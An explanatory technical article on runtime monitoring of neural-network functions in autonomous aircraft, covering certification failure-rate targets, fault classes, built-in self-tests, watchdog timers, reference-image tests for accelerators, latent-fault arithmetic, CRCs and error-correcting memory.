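# Runtime monitoring of AI decision functions in autonomous aircraft

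## What can go wrong in an AI flight function, and why it is monitored in flight

Runtime monitoring means checking an aircraft's software during flight with a separate component, called a *monitor*, that judges whether to trust an output and can reject it before it affects the flight. Engineers have long monitored autopilots and sensors in this way. Autonomous aircraft are harder to monitor because part of their software is learned. Engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing out its rules, and nobody can tell by inspecting the finished network how it will handle the next input. A *decision function* is an AI component whose output (a position estimate, a path, a command) affects how the aircraft flies.

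### A runway finder and a path generator

A small cargo aircraft with no pilot aboard might approach an airfield using a nose camera that takes ten images a second. A neural network marks the corners of the runway in each image, and software uses geometry to estimate the aircraft's position from those corners and the runway's known dimensions. The guidance software steers by this estimate, so an error in the network's output directly affects the steering. Three kilometres out, an error of one degree in the runway's direction shifts the estimate sideways by about 52 metres, which is more than the width of a common 45-metre runway.

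About every second, a path generator uses the aircraft's position, the wind, the terrain and the nearby traffic to update the route the autopilot follows. *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes flight tests of a drone system that does a similar job. It detected other aircraft, projected their flight paths and generated avoidance commands. Paths are harder to check than positions. A runway is in one place, so the error in a position estimate is a distance in metres, but many routes around a hill are acceptable, so a monitor can often confirm only that the chosen one stays clear of the hill and that the aircraft can fly it.

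The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates learned AI, which the designer freezes before flight, from learning AI, which keeps adapting in operation. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for different safety methods for each. Both networks here are learned AI, and each always gives the same output for the same image.

Little of this is in use in civil aviation. Regulators had certified no safety-critical AI for civil aircraft by October 2025, according to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. The leading candidate was Daedalean's PilotEye, a camera system that uses a neural network to detect other aircraft. The trade publication AIN (2025) expected it to be certified by the end of that year. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that the AI programme manager at the European Union Aviation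 Safety Agency (EASA) gave early 2026 as a possible date for an AI traffic detector. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* still described AI as a support to airline operations, with safety-critical roles yet to come.

Camera-based landing is at an earlier stage. Daedalean had tested such a system with the helicopter maker Leonardo by spring 2024, but a year later Leonardo had not yet chosen an aircraft for it (AIN, 2025). Military programmes also test learned software in flight. Dassault Aviation (2026) has flown two AI algorithms on its Rafale fighter.

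Collision avoidance is a partial exception. According to the FAA, the newest standard, ACAS X, rests on risk models that developers produced through machine learning, and Vigilant's drone system uses ACAS X algorithms. Daleo (2026) reports in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* that a Cessna Caravan taxied, took off and landed autonomously in New Mexico in October 2026. Hand-written software can do all three, so such reports are weak evidence that an aircraft uses machine learning.

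The rules are also still being developed. EASA (2026) took comments until August on draft guidance that for the first time explores "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September the agency was still moving toward requirements for particular fields of aviation.

### Severity classes, failure rates and assurance levels

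Regulators require higher reliability where a failure would have worse consequences. A designer lists the *failure conditions*, the ways faults could affect the aircraft or the people in it, and assigns each a severity class. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the classes and rates below for large transport airplanes. The last column adds the *design assurance level* (DAL) that industry standards normally attach to each class.

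| Severity class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
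| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the one-in-a-billion figure from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes about 100 failure conditions that could each be fatal and allots each a hundredth of the total. EASA plans to hold electric air taxis to the same figure when they carry passengers over congested areas.

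The rate applies to a failure condition, while the assurance level (DAL) applies to a component and describes how rigorously its makers must develop and check it. Engineers build a DAL A program under the strictest process, but nobody has measured it failing only once in a billion hours. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that the software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities. The level also doesn't depend on the algorithm. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, study a network that recognises which lamps a technician has connected to an aircraft computer. The same technique needs DAL A when it runs the emergency lighting and DAL D when it runs the ordinary cabin lights. Daedalean's traffic detector, which assists a pilot, is aiming for DAL C.

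The FAA also tells designers to assume that any single element will fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and with rare exceptions the result must not be catastrophic. If a wrong runway position could by itself destroy a pilotless aircraft, the design needs a safeguard independent of the runway finder, such as a monitor, no matter how accurate the runway finder is.

### From accuracy per image to failures per hour

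Suppose the runway network gets 99% of its images right. At ten images a second, it processes 36,000 in an hour and gets about 360 of them wrong. This error rate can't be compared directly with the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which applies to failure conditions. A single misread image is not yet a failure condition, because the software downstream combines many images before the aircraft acts.

Pai works through a case of this sort, a system that warns a crew taxiing towards a no-entry sign. The system has time for 12 images of the sign and raises the warning if the network detects the sign in at least 6. The warning therefore fails when 7 or more images miss. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, then

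P(no warning) = Σ C(12, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed from m = 7 to m = 12.

The safety assessment allows this to happen in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. For a network that detects the sign in only 90% of images (p = 0.1), the formula gives a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit. At 99%, it gives roughly 8 × 10⁻¹².

That last number is far too optimistic because it assumes that the images are independent. Twelve images taken within a few seconds show nearly the same scene. If glare hides the sign in one of them, it probably hides it in all, and a fixed network will repeat its mistake for as long as the picture stays much the same. In the extreme case, where misses always come in whole runs of twelve, a network with 99% accuracy per image gives a warning that fails about 1% of the time. The same per-image accuracy is therefore compatible with failure rates more than nine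 orders of magnitude apart. Pai grants that the images are correlated and uses the formula only to set a requirement for the network. Engineers have to test the network on realistic image sequences to show that it meets that requirement.

The probability per use of the function must still be converted to a probability per flight hour. The FAA divides the probability over a typical flight by the flight's length. On two-hour flights with one landing each, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore allows 2 × 10⁻⁹ per landing.

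### Why testing cannot reach the rarest rates

Flight testing the whole system and counting failures would take impractically long for the most severe failure conditions. If failures occur at a constant rate, N hours without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/N per hour. For a minor condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per hour, that means 3,000 failure-free hours, which is a modest test programme. A major condition needs 300,000 hours, a hazardous one 30 million, and a catastrophic one 3 billion, or about 340 years of continuous flight by a thousand aircraft. A single failure during those hours invalidates the result, and the count must restart whenever the network is retrained.

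Testing on stored images is cheaper but gives a coarser measurement. Pai calculates that estimating the sign detector's error rate to within 0.012 requires 26,393 independent samples, and halving that tolerance quadruples the number. No image collection assembled this way comes close to the precision needed to confirm an error rate of one in a billion.

The FAA accepts that exhaustive tests may also be impossible for complex conventional avionics. It relies instead on disciplined development, in which engineers trace every requirement to the design and check that the design meets it. This assumes a designer can explain every aspect of the system, and the FAA concedes that such explanations do not readily extend to AI. The other traditional safeguard is the pilot. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 study for NASA by Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, notes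 that current practice relies on handing control from the automation to a human when something goes wrong. An aircraft with nobody aboard has to do the equivalent automatically.

A monitor also allows a less strict reliability target for the decision function. The FAA gives an example of a catastrophe that requires two failures, one of which can remain hidden. If the hidden failure is present one-thousandth of the time, the other may occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, because the product is 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the hidden failure is a dead monitor, the decision function's permitted failure rate is a thousand times higher than it would be without a monitor. This calculation is valid only if the monitor and the decision function fail independently, which is difficult to ensure.

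### Seven classes of fault

"Failure" covers several quite different events, and a safeguard that catches one may be useless against another.

| Fault class | What has happened | Example in the runway finder |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hardware fault | A component has broken and stays broken | One memory cell always reads zero |
| Transient hardware fault | A component misbehaves once, then works again | A particle of cosmic radiation flips a bit during a calculation |
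| Corrupted data | Images, messages or stored weights (the numbers that training has set) have changed, or data arrive late | The computer receives the same frozen image for two seconds |
| Sensor fault | The sensor's output no longer matches the scene | A knock has turned the camera by one degree |
| Coding error | A programmer has made a mistake | The geometry routine confuses feet with metres |
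| Use outside the domain | Conditions differ from those the design covers | Snow hides the runway, and the design covers only bare surfaces |
| Learned error inside the domain | The network gives a wrong answer in conditions the design does cover | On a clear day the network marks the taxiway beside the runway |

The "domain" in the table is the *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated conditions under which the decision function is designed to work.

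In the last class of failure, the network gives a wrong answer even though the camera and processor are working correctly and the weather is within limits. The network was trained on a finite set of examples, and its output is wrong for some inputs that fall between them. Because the network is fixed, the same view produces the same error again, in every aircraft that carries that network.

Standard aviation terms do not fit such an error well. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. It calls a design mistake an "error", which may cause failures but does not count as one. A learned error resembles a design mistake, except that no engineer can find the faulty line of code and correct it. Pai proposes treating every incorrect response as a failure, with a probability equal to the share of real-world inputs that produce an incorrect response, and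 acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice.

Whether a failure counts as a learned error or as use outside the domain depends on how carefully someone has written the domain down. If the document specifies "daylight" and the network fails when a low sun shines on wet asphalt, the failure is a learned error inside the domain, but it would count as use outside the domain if the document excluded those conditions. Pai traces most failures of learned models, especially those under disturbed or abnormal inputs, to a poorly specified domain. This view is useful to designers but helps less in flight, where the aircraft meets the low sun however the document classifies it.

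### Lost output and misleading output

A fault, whatever its cause, can lead to *loss of function* or *misleading output*. In a loss of function, the output stops or is flagged as invalid, so the rest of the aircraft can react. With misleading output, the function keeps producing answers that look normal but are wrong. If the runway finder stops giving a position three kilometres from the airfield, the aircraft can climb away and try again. If it gives a position 52 metres to one side and nothing detects the error, the aircraft descends towards the grass beside the runway.

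Even specialists confuse the loss of a function with a missed detection. Pai revised an earlier safety assessment of the no-entry-sign system and found that it had treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. But a warning can also be missing because the network has not detected the sign, even when all the equipment is on and available.

Luettig and colleagues show that errors in a single device can differ widely in severity. If their network classifies a healthy lamp as broken, the lamp gets early maintenance, which is a minor condition. If it classifies a broken lamp as healthy, the lamp stays dark when someone needs it, which is major. If it mistakes other equipment for a lamp and powers it accordingly, it may cause a fire, which is catastrophic. Losing a function can also be severe. In their assessment, losing the cabin lights has no safety effect, but losing all the emergency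 lighting is hazardous. For a pilotless aircraft a few metres above the runway, losing the position estimate could be just as serious.

When a monitor raises an alarm, the aircraft loses the function instead of acting on misleading output, but the monitor does not supply the correct output. This is worthwhile when the aircraft has a backup to fly on. A *false alarm*, the rejection of a correct output, takes away a working function with no benefit. The FAA therefore has designers assess nuisance alerts as well as missed ones.

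### Five safeguards, and what "black-box" means

Designers have five main kinds of monitoring to choose from:

- *Self-tests* exercise the equipment with a known stimulus and compare the result with a known answer.
- *Integrity checks* detect data, stored weights or computations that have changed or arrived late.
- *Redundancy* runs several channels side by side, and a voter compares their outputs and selects or combines them.
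- *Domain bounds* reject conditions, inputs and commands that lie outside stated limits.
- *Reduced-model surveillance* compares the function's output, or the aircraft's response, with the prediction of a simpler, separately built model.

When one of them raises an alarm, a simpler and more thoroughly assured backup function can take over, an arrangement known as run-time assurance.

All five can work as *black-box safeguards*, which use the decision function's inputs, outputs and hardware status without examining its internal reasoning. The output includes its timing and any confidence score the network provides. An integrity check does read the stored weights, but only to confirm that the file matches a reference copy, not to interpret what any weight contributes. The term excludes mathematical proofs about the network and methods that examine the activity of its inner layers or trace which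 part of an image led to an answer.

Engineers can build a black-box monitor from conventional software, assure it by conventional means, and often keep it when they retrain the network. But this kind of monitor gives little help in diagnosing faults, a difficulty that Alves and colleagues associate with treating learned modules as black boxes. If a network locates the runway by the hangar next to it, for example, the monitor will detect no problem on any approach until someone removes the hangar.

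## Self-tests: checking the equipment with known questions

Self-tests mainly look for broken hardware. A memory cell that always reads zero may do no harm for hours, until the system has to use it to process an image. A test with a known answer can find the fault before then. Avionics engineers call such checks *built-in tests* and sort them by when they run.

### Tests at power-up, on request and in flight

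The T-45C, a US Navy training jet, has the usual set of self-tests. According to the U.S. Navy's *Multi-Function Display and Navigation System Operation*, the power-up test is the most extensive and starts automatically when the equipment receives electrical power with the aircraft's weight on its wheels. The pilot can also start a shorter *initiated* test, but only on the ground because it interrupts normal operation. The U.S. Navy's *Engineering Review* also describes a *continuous* test, which runs in the background while the equipment operates.

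A power-up test on the runway finder's computer might start with the processor running a fixed series of additions, multiplications and jumps and comparing the results with stored values. The test then writes a 0 to every memory cell, works up through the addresses checking each 0 and replacing it with a 1, works back down checking each 1 and replacing it with a 0, and reads every cell once more. This detects any cell stuck at 0 or 1, and many faults in which writing to one cell disturbs another. A checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, confirms that the program and the weights are intact. Finally, the computer sends out a known signal and reads it back through one of its own inputs. An autopilot's test also commands the control surfaces to move slightly and measures whether they do.

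After a failure at this stage, the aircraft's software has to block the take-off itself, because there is no pilot to read a warning. A technician can then use an initiated test to find which replaceable unit has failed, as IEEE's *Built-in Test* describes.

According to the same guide, continuous tests monitor supply voltages, out-of-range sensor readings, communication errors and the processor's status registers. Most of these tests observe the system without giving it a known input, and a multiplier can be broken even when the voltages are normal. Designers therefore add periodic tests, which split the processor and memory tests into pieces small enough to run between images. To test a block of memory in use, the computer copies its contents elsewhere, runs the test and copies them back. If a periodic test fails in flight, the computer typically repeats it, then marks its output invalid,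 and the aircraft has to continue without the function.

### Watchdog timers

A processor that has stopped cannot report its own failure, so a *watchdog timer* detects it. The watchdog is a separate counter, preferably with its own clock, that counts down from a set value. The software must restart the count before it reaches zero. Otherwise, the watchdog resets the processor or disconnects its output.

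The runway finder processes an image every 100 milliseconds. A watchdog set to 250 milliseconds allows one late image but trips on a longer stall. An aircraft flying at 50 metres a second covers 12.5 metres before the watchdog trips. The reset may take many seconds because the computer has to reload the network, so a reset on final approach effectively means losing the function.

A routine that runs automatically every few milliseconds may keep restarting the watchdog after the image processing has frozen. It is safer to restart the watchdog only after every stage of an image's processing has finished. A *windowed* watchdog also trips when the restart comes too early, which catches a program that is skipping steps. Some watchdogs send the processor a number and require the correct arithmetic reply, which is a small self-test. None of these watchdogs detects wrong positions if the processor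 produces them on schedule.

### Reference images for a neural network

The idea applies directly to a neural network. Engineers run a few images through the network on a healthy computer and store both the images and the outputs. In flight, the computer occasionally runs one of these images through the deployed network and compares the result with the stored output. The two should match exactly because the network's weights are fixed after training. But parallel processors may add numbers in a varying order, which can change how the results are rounded, so designers must either fix the order or allow a small tolerance.

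Choosing the images is harder because a defective multiplier gives a wrong product only for some pairs of numbers, and later layers of the network may cancel the error. A good test image has to trigger an error that is still detectable at the point of comparison.

In *Image Test Libraries for the on-line self-test of functional units*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) built test images for a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many multiplications in parallel. They first worked out which of its 128 multipliers handles which pixels and weights in the network's first layer. Test-generation software then searched for pixel values that, multiplied by the network's real weights, would expose *stuck-at faults*, in which a wire stays at 0 or 1 whatever the input. They placed each value where it would reach the right multiplier with the right weight. In simulation, six of these images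 exposed about 95% of the multiplier faults, compared with about 85% for six ordinary photographs. An earlier method they describe exposed a larger share of faults by also changing the weights, but it needed more than 6,000 test programs and could run only at boot or reset.

Ruospo and colleagues compare results after the first layer, before later layers can mask an error. This requires access to the inside of the network, so the test is not strictly a black-box safeguard. In *Image Test Libraries for the in-field test of ultra-low-power devices*, Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025) instead compare the final answer of a network that recognises handwritten digits on a small microcontroller. They placed test values in one image and adjusted the other pixels until the network gave all ten digits almost equal confidence, so that a slight arithmetic error would change the answer.

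The special image exposed 96.01% of the sampled faults, while an ordinary picture of a digit exposed 94.93%. The sampling error was 3.8 percentage points, so the special image may offer very little advantage. The network uses 8-bit numbers, which form only 65,536 possible pairs, and its first layer performs 117,600 multiplications on a single multiplier, so almost any picture tests that hardware thoroughly. An image filled with test values did worst, at 90.40%, because the errors it caused were often too small to change the answer. Small errors should be easier to see in a runway finder, because it outputs coordinates rather than a choice among ten digits.

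Other tests check the arithmetic hardware without passing an image through the network. *A Structured Method to Generate Self-Test Libraries for Tensor Cores* (Limas Sierra, Guerrero Balaguera and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that feeds prepared matrices to tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply whole matrices at once. The prepared matrices exposed 97.35% of the faults, compared with 80–82% for random matrices, which require no knowledge of the chip's design. The prepared set takes 37.5 million clock cycles, or about 27 milliseconds at 1.4 gigahertz, which is more than a quarter of the time between two runway images. But the 280 multiplications in the set can run separately. Running ten of them after each image would add about a millisecond each time and complete the set in under three seconds.

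*Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes test circuits added to the chip. The chip is a grid of multipliers that holds one batch of weights at a time, and four tests run each time a new batch arrives, before any image data. In the first, every input is 1, so each column of the grid outputs the sum of its weights, and the chip adds the stored negative of that sum. With weights of 3, −1 and 5, the column outputs 7, the chip adds −7, and a healthy column gives 0. In the second test, the inputs and the starting value are all −1, so the column outputs −8, and adding 7 gives −1. In binary, −8 is 7 with every bit flipped, so the two tests together drive each output bit to both 0 and 1 and reveal any bit stuck at either value. The other two tests check the circuits that select the inputs and pass them along.

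The tests miss about 6% of the faults, most of them inside the multipliers. Peltekis and colleagues argue that a chip that passes will still, with very high certainty, compute correctly with its current weights. This claim seems too strong, because real images produce a much wider range of inputs than the few values in the tests, and some of those inputs could use the paths that the tests leave idle.

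Two further methods reach 100% coverage. *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2023) describes a method that needs only one test input for accelerators built from memristors, devices that store a weight as an electrical resistance. The other method, which Dina Moussa presented according to the programme of the IEEE International Test Conference, *ITC 2025* (2025), fits a set of test inputs to the available memory.

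| Work | Hardware tested | Test inputs | Faults exposed | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruospo and colleagues | 128 GPU multipliers | 6 or 8 images, depending on the network | 94.74% or 95.46% | 0.35 or 0.36 ms |
| Porsia and colleagues | One microcontroller multiplier | 1 image | 96.01% | One pass through the network |
| Limas Sierra and colleagues | Arithmetic units of tensor cores | 840 matrices | 97.35% | 37.5 million cycles |
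| Peltekis and colleagues | 8 × 8 grid of multipliers | 4 tests per batch of weights | 94.1–94.3% | 0.5–2% added to the network's run time |
| Ahmed and Tahoori | Memristor accelerator | 1 input | 100% | One pass through the network |

These percentages cannot be ranked, because each group divides by its own list of faults. Of 88,880 faults, Limas Sierra and colleagues leave out 6,628 that could never cause a failure in operation. Ruospo and colleagues simulate an open-source multiplier in place of the one in the actual chip. None of the figures covers a complete flight computer, with its ordinary memory, scheduling circuits and connections.

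### How long a fault can stay hidden

A fault that has occurred but that nobody has noticed is a *latent failure*. Suppose faults arise at a constant rate λ per hour and a test every T hours finds them all. At a time t after a clean test, the probability that a fault is present is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small. This grows steadily from 0 to λT over the interval, so its average is

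average probability of a hidden fault ≈ λT/2.

Suppose the self-test covers only 90% of faults and full maintenance finds the rest. With a fault rate of λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, a self-test every 10 hours and maintenance every 500, the covered faults contribute 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ × 10/2 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ to the average probability of an undetected fault. The uncovered faults contribute 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ × 500/2 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, more than five times as much, although they are only a tenth of all faults.

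| Arrangement | Covered faults | Uncovered faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% coverage, test every 10 h, maintenance every 500 h | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.95 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Same, but test every hour | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.55 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Same, but maintenance every 100 h | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Same, but 99% coverage | 4.95 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.45 × 10⁻⁵ |

Testing ten times as often removes about 14% of the exposure. Raising the coverage to 99% removes three quarters of it.

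The coverage in this formula is a share of the whole computer's failure rate, which is not what the accelerator studies measure. If multipliers accounted for a fifth of that rate, a test that exposed 95% of multiplier faults would cover 19% of the total. The hidden-fault probability would then be about 2 × 10⁻³, only slightly lower than the 2.5 × 10⁻³ with no self-test.

An average also understates the risk on the worst flights. *The Arsenal Companion*, on the mathematics website MathPages, gives the probability for a particular flight as the chance that the fault was already there at the start plus the chance that it arises during the flight. For the uncovered faults above, a two-hour flight 400 hours after maintenance begins with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and adds only 2 × 10⁻⁶. According to MathPages, the updated US rule uses the value at the end of the interval, λT, which is twice the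 average. PTC's *SAE Fault Tree Calculations* explains that if a test has shown an item to be working at the start of every flight, the exposure time is just the length of the flight. This is a good reason to run the most thorough test at power-up.

### Testing the monitor

On an uneventful flight, neither a failed monitor nor a working one raises alarms. To tell them apart, a self-test has to give the monitor an input it should reject, such as a runway position 200 metres to one side of the true one, and check that it raises an alarm. On the ground, the test can also confirm that the backup function takes control, but designers would normally block this step in flight, so the switch to the backup remains untested until landing.

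In the FAA's two-failure example, the hidden failure can be present at most one-thousandth of the time. By the formula, a monitor that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour meets that limit on average if a complete test runs every 200 hours, or every 100 hours if the limit applies to the last flight before the test.

Complete tests are hard to design. A worked example from PTC, which sells software for such calculations, assumes that the test verifies only 95% of the monitor's operation. If maintenance never tested the other 5% during a 20,000-hour service life, that part alone would give an average of 5 × 10⁻³, five times the limit.

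*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations for NASA, also calls for false and missed alarms to trigger a self-test. It asks that the monitor be as independent as possible of the function it watches, and that whatever disables the function not disable the monitor. The same reasoning applies to the self-test, since a faulty processor that checks its own answers may also get the comparison wrong.

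### Faults that self-tests miss

If radiation flips a bit during a single calculation, a later test can't detect the error because no trace of it remains. If radiation flips a bit in a stored weight, the error lasts until the computer reloads the weights. Testing with a reference image may reveal this kind of error, but error-correcting memory handles it more directly.

Test frequency matters a great deal for intermittent faults, which come and go. Suppose a cracked solder joint fails 1% of the time, at random. A brief test has a 1% chance of catching it, so it takes 69 tests to reach an even chance. Running 69 tests takes 690 hours at one test every 10 hours, but just over a minute at one test a second.

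Some faults also appear only under particular conditions. A chip may compute correctly in a cool hangar but fail when a heavy workload makes its supply voltage dip. At the IEEE International Test Conference, Farshad Firouzi presented a method in which a language model writes test programs that cause such dips, to provoke errors that existing tests struggle to catch.

The test also misses learned errors, because the stored answer came from the same network. If the network marks the taxiway instead of the runway in a reference image, the stored answer is the taxiway too, and a healthy computer passes by reproducing the mistake. Engineers could store the true runway position instead, but then every aircraft with that network would fail the test, and the engineers would have found the problem before the first flight. The test misses coding errors in the same way, because the mistaken routine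 also produced the stored answer. It also misses a camera knocked out of line, because the stored image enters the computer without passing through the lens. Testing the camera requires a real object at a known position, such as a marked board beside the parking stand.

### Costs

The run times in the accelerator studies are short partly because the images are small, only 32 pixels square in the work of Ruospo and colleagues. The runway finder takes as long to process a full-size reference image as a real one. If the computer has no time to spare, it must skip one camera image for each test image. At one test every ten seconds, it skips 1% of camera images, and a set of six test images takes a minute. Peltekis and colleagues' method requires adding circuits that take up 3% of the chip area, so it can't be used on a chip that is bought finished. Engineers also have to record new reference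 outputs each time the network is retrained, and test images built around the old weights may lose coverage.

Frequent tests also produce more *nuisance failures*, in which healthy equipment fails the test because of a voltage dip at start-up, a sensor that is still warming up or a result that arrives late. A test that wrongly fails once in 100,000 runs would rarely cause trouble if it ran once per flight, but if it ran after every image, 36,000 times an hour, it would shut down a working runway finder about every three hours. Requiring two failures in a row cuts the rate of false shutdowns to about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour if the causes are independent, but it also makes intermittent faults harder to catch.

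Some tests are dangerous at the wrong moment. A memory test can erase data in use, and a test of elevator travel is unsafe on final approach. Designers therefore block such tests in flight, for instance with the switch that senses weight on the wheels, and must then consider what happens if that switch fails. A reference image also carries some risk because it produces a plausible runway position. Unless the software keeps that output away from the guidance, the aircraft will steer for the runway in the stored picture.

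## Integrity checks: detecting corrupted data, weights and computations

A self-test uses prepared inputs, so it can miss an error that happens only once, while the computer is processing a real image. Integrity checks work on the live data. They attach a little extra information to an image, weight or result and later test whether the two still match.

In the runway finder, data can go wrong at every step from the camera to the steering command, and different steps need different checks.

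### How often radiation flips a bit

High-energy particles from space can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a *single-event upset*. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that this happens quite often at cruising altitude. Daniels co-wrote DO-178C, the main standard for avionics software.

The University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* describes a study of how space weather affects aircraft electronics. According to 24 Kanal's *Чи загрожують екстремальні сонячні бурі літакам і їхнім пасажирам*, the study estimates that a one-gigabyte memory chip flying at 12,000 metres over a pole would have about four errors an hour in calm conditions and 4,000 an hour at the peak of a solar storm like that of 1956. *Single event upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre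 SIDC, cites a peak of around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte for the much weaker storm of November 2025.

If the runway network's weights fill 100 megabytes, the calm rate gives 0.4 errors an hour. A small cargo aircraft would have a lower rate because it flies lower and rarely near a pole, and most flipped bits do no harm. But 0.4 per hour is four million times the limit for a hazardous failure condition, so a designer can't ignore these errors.

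### Late, frozen and missing images

The camera attaches the time and a sequence number to each image. The computer subtracts that time from its own clock time and rejects any image older than, say, 150 milliseconds. A gap in the sequence numbers reveals a lost image, and a repeated number reveals a duplicate. Without these checks, an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second could steer by a two-second-old image that puts it 100 metres behind its true position.

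Each check can detect errors that the other misses. An 8-bit counter returns to zero after 256 images, so an image that arrives exactly 25.6 seconds late has the expected number, but the time check detects the delay. The time check can miss a late image if the two clocks disagree. If the camera's clock runs 200 milliseconds ahead, an image that is 300 milliseconds old appears to be only 100 milliseconds old.

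Neither check works if the image sensor freezes while the electronics behind it keep attaching new times and numbers to the same picture. The computer can detect this by comparing successive images. Electrical noise makes every new image slightly different, so two that match in every pixel are almost certainly the same picture.

### Range and rate limits

A range limit rejects values that are physically impossible, such as a negative airspeed. A rate limit rejects changes that are too fast. At 50 metres a second, the aircraft moves 5 metres between images, so the software might accept a change in position of up to 8 metres to allow for noise.

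This limit would reject a sudden sideways jump of 52 metres, the error that a one-degree mistake in the runway's direction causes at three kilometres. But if a knock turned the camera by one degree before the approach began, the error would be present from the first image. It would shrink by about 9 centimetres per image as the aircraft got closer, far too slowly for a rate limit to catch. Comparing the position with one from a second sensor would reveal the error.

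If the software rejects a position and keeps comparing new ones with the last accepted position under the same 8-metre limit, it will soon reject correct positions too, because the aircraft keeps moving. The permitted distance therefore has to grow with time, and after about a second it is large enough to let the 52-metre error through. A rate limit can handle a brief glitch, but a persistent error has to trigger an alarm within that second.

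### Cyclic redundancy checks on messages and weights

A flipped bit often leaves a value within its limits, so the sender adds a checksum called a *cyclic redundancy check* (CRC) to the message. The receiver recomputes the CRC and rejects the message if the two don't match.

The computation is a long division in binary that uses the exclusive-or operation (XOR) instead of subtraction. XOR gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. Suppose the message is 1101 and the agreed divisor is 1011. The sender adds three zeros to the message, then repeatedly lines up the divisor with the leftmost remaining 1:

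| Current value | Divisor, shifted | Result of XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 1101000 | 1011000 | 0110000 |
| 0110000 | 0101100 | 0011100 |
| 0011100 | 0010110 | 0001010 |
| 0001010 | 0001011 | 0000001 |

The remainder, 001, replaces the three zeros, and the sender transmits 1101001. Dividing this number in the same way leaves 000. If interference flips the third bit, the receiver gets 1111001, and the division leaves 110, which reveals the error.

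Real systems often use a CRC with a 32-bit remainder. It detects every error confined to 32 consecutive bits, and longer random corruption has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of going undetected. The CRC can detect only corruption that occurs after the sender computes it. If the camera's memory corrupts an image before then, the CRC will match the corrupted image.

CRCs also protect stored weights. Engineers compute the CRC when they release the network, and the aircraft recomputes it at power-up and during flight. If the computer checks one megabyte after each image, it needs 100 images, or 10 seconds, to check 100 megabytes, so a damaged weight may affect up to 100 images before the check finds it. The computer then reloads the damaged block from a protected copy. Daniels notes that the guidance accompanying DO-178C lists CRCs and periodic checksums among the common protections against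 upsets.

### Error-correcting memory

*Error-correcting memory* (ECC memory) can repair a flipped bit as soon as the processor reads it. A simple version uses a seven-bit word with four data bits, and three check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. Check bit 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check bit 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The memory sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s. If bit 5 flips, the groups for check bits 1 and 4 then contain an odd number of 1s, while the group for check bit 2 stays even. The memory adds 1 and 4 to locate the error at position 5, and flips that bit back.

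Computers commonly add 8 check bits to every 64-bit word of data, which takes 12.5% more memory. The check bits allow the memory to correct any single wrong bit in a word and detect any two, but three wrong bits can look like one, and the memory then changes a correct bit. To stop errors from building up, the computer regularly reads through the whole memory and rewrites any word that needs correction, a process called *scrubbing*.

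Airliners typically use such memory, according to Daniels, but it doesn't protect the cache and registers inside the processor. Software can provide some of the missing protection. The Airbus A380's landing gear software, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. When one copy disagreed, the software restored it from the other two. Pont (2025) explains in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* that two copies are enough to detect corruption, but recovery takes three. Keeping three copies of 100 megabytes of weights would take a lot of memory, so a designer would more likely triplicate only a few values, such as the final position.

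### Checking a matrix multiplication

Arithmetic can go wrong even when the stored data is intact. The simplest check is to repeat the calculation and compare the results, but this doubles the work. Neural networks allow a check that takes less computation, because most of their running time is spent multiplying matrices. A monitor can calculate in advance what the rows and columns of a product should add up to, then compare those sums with the actual result.

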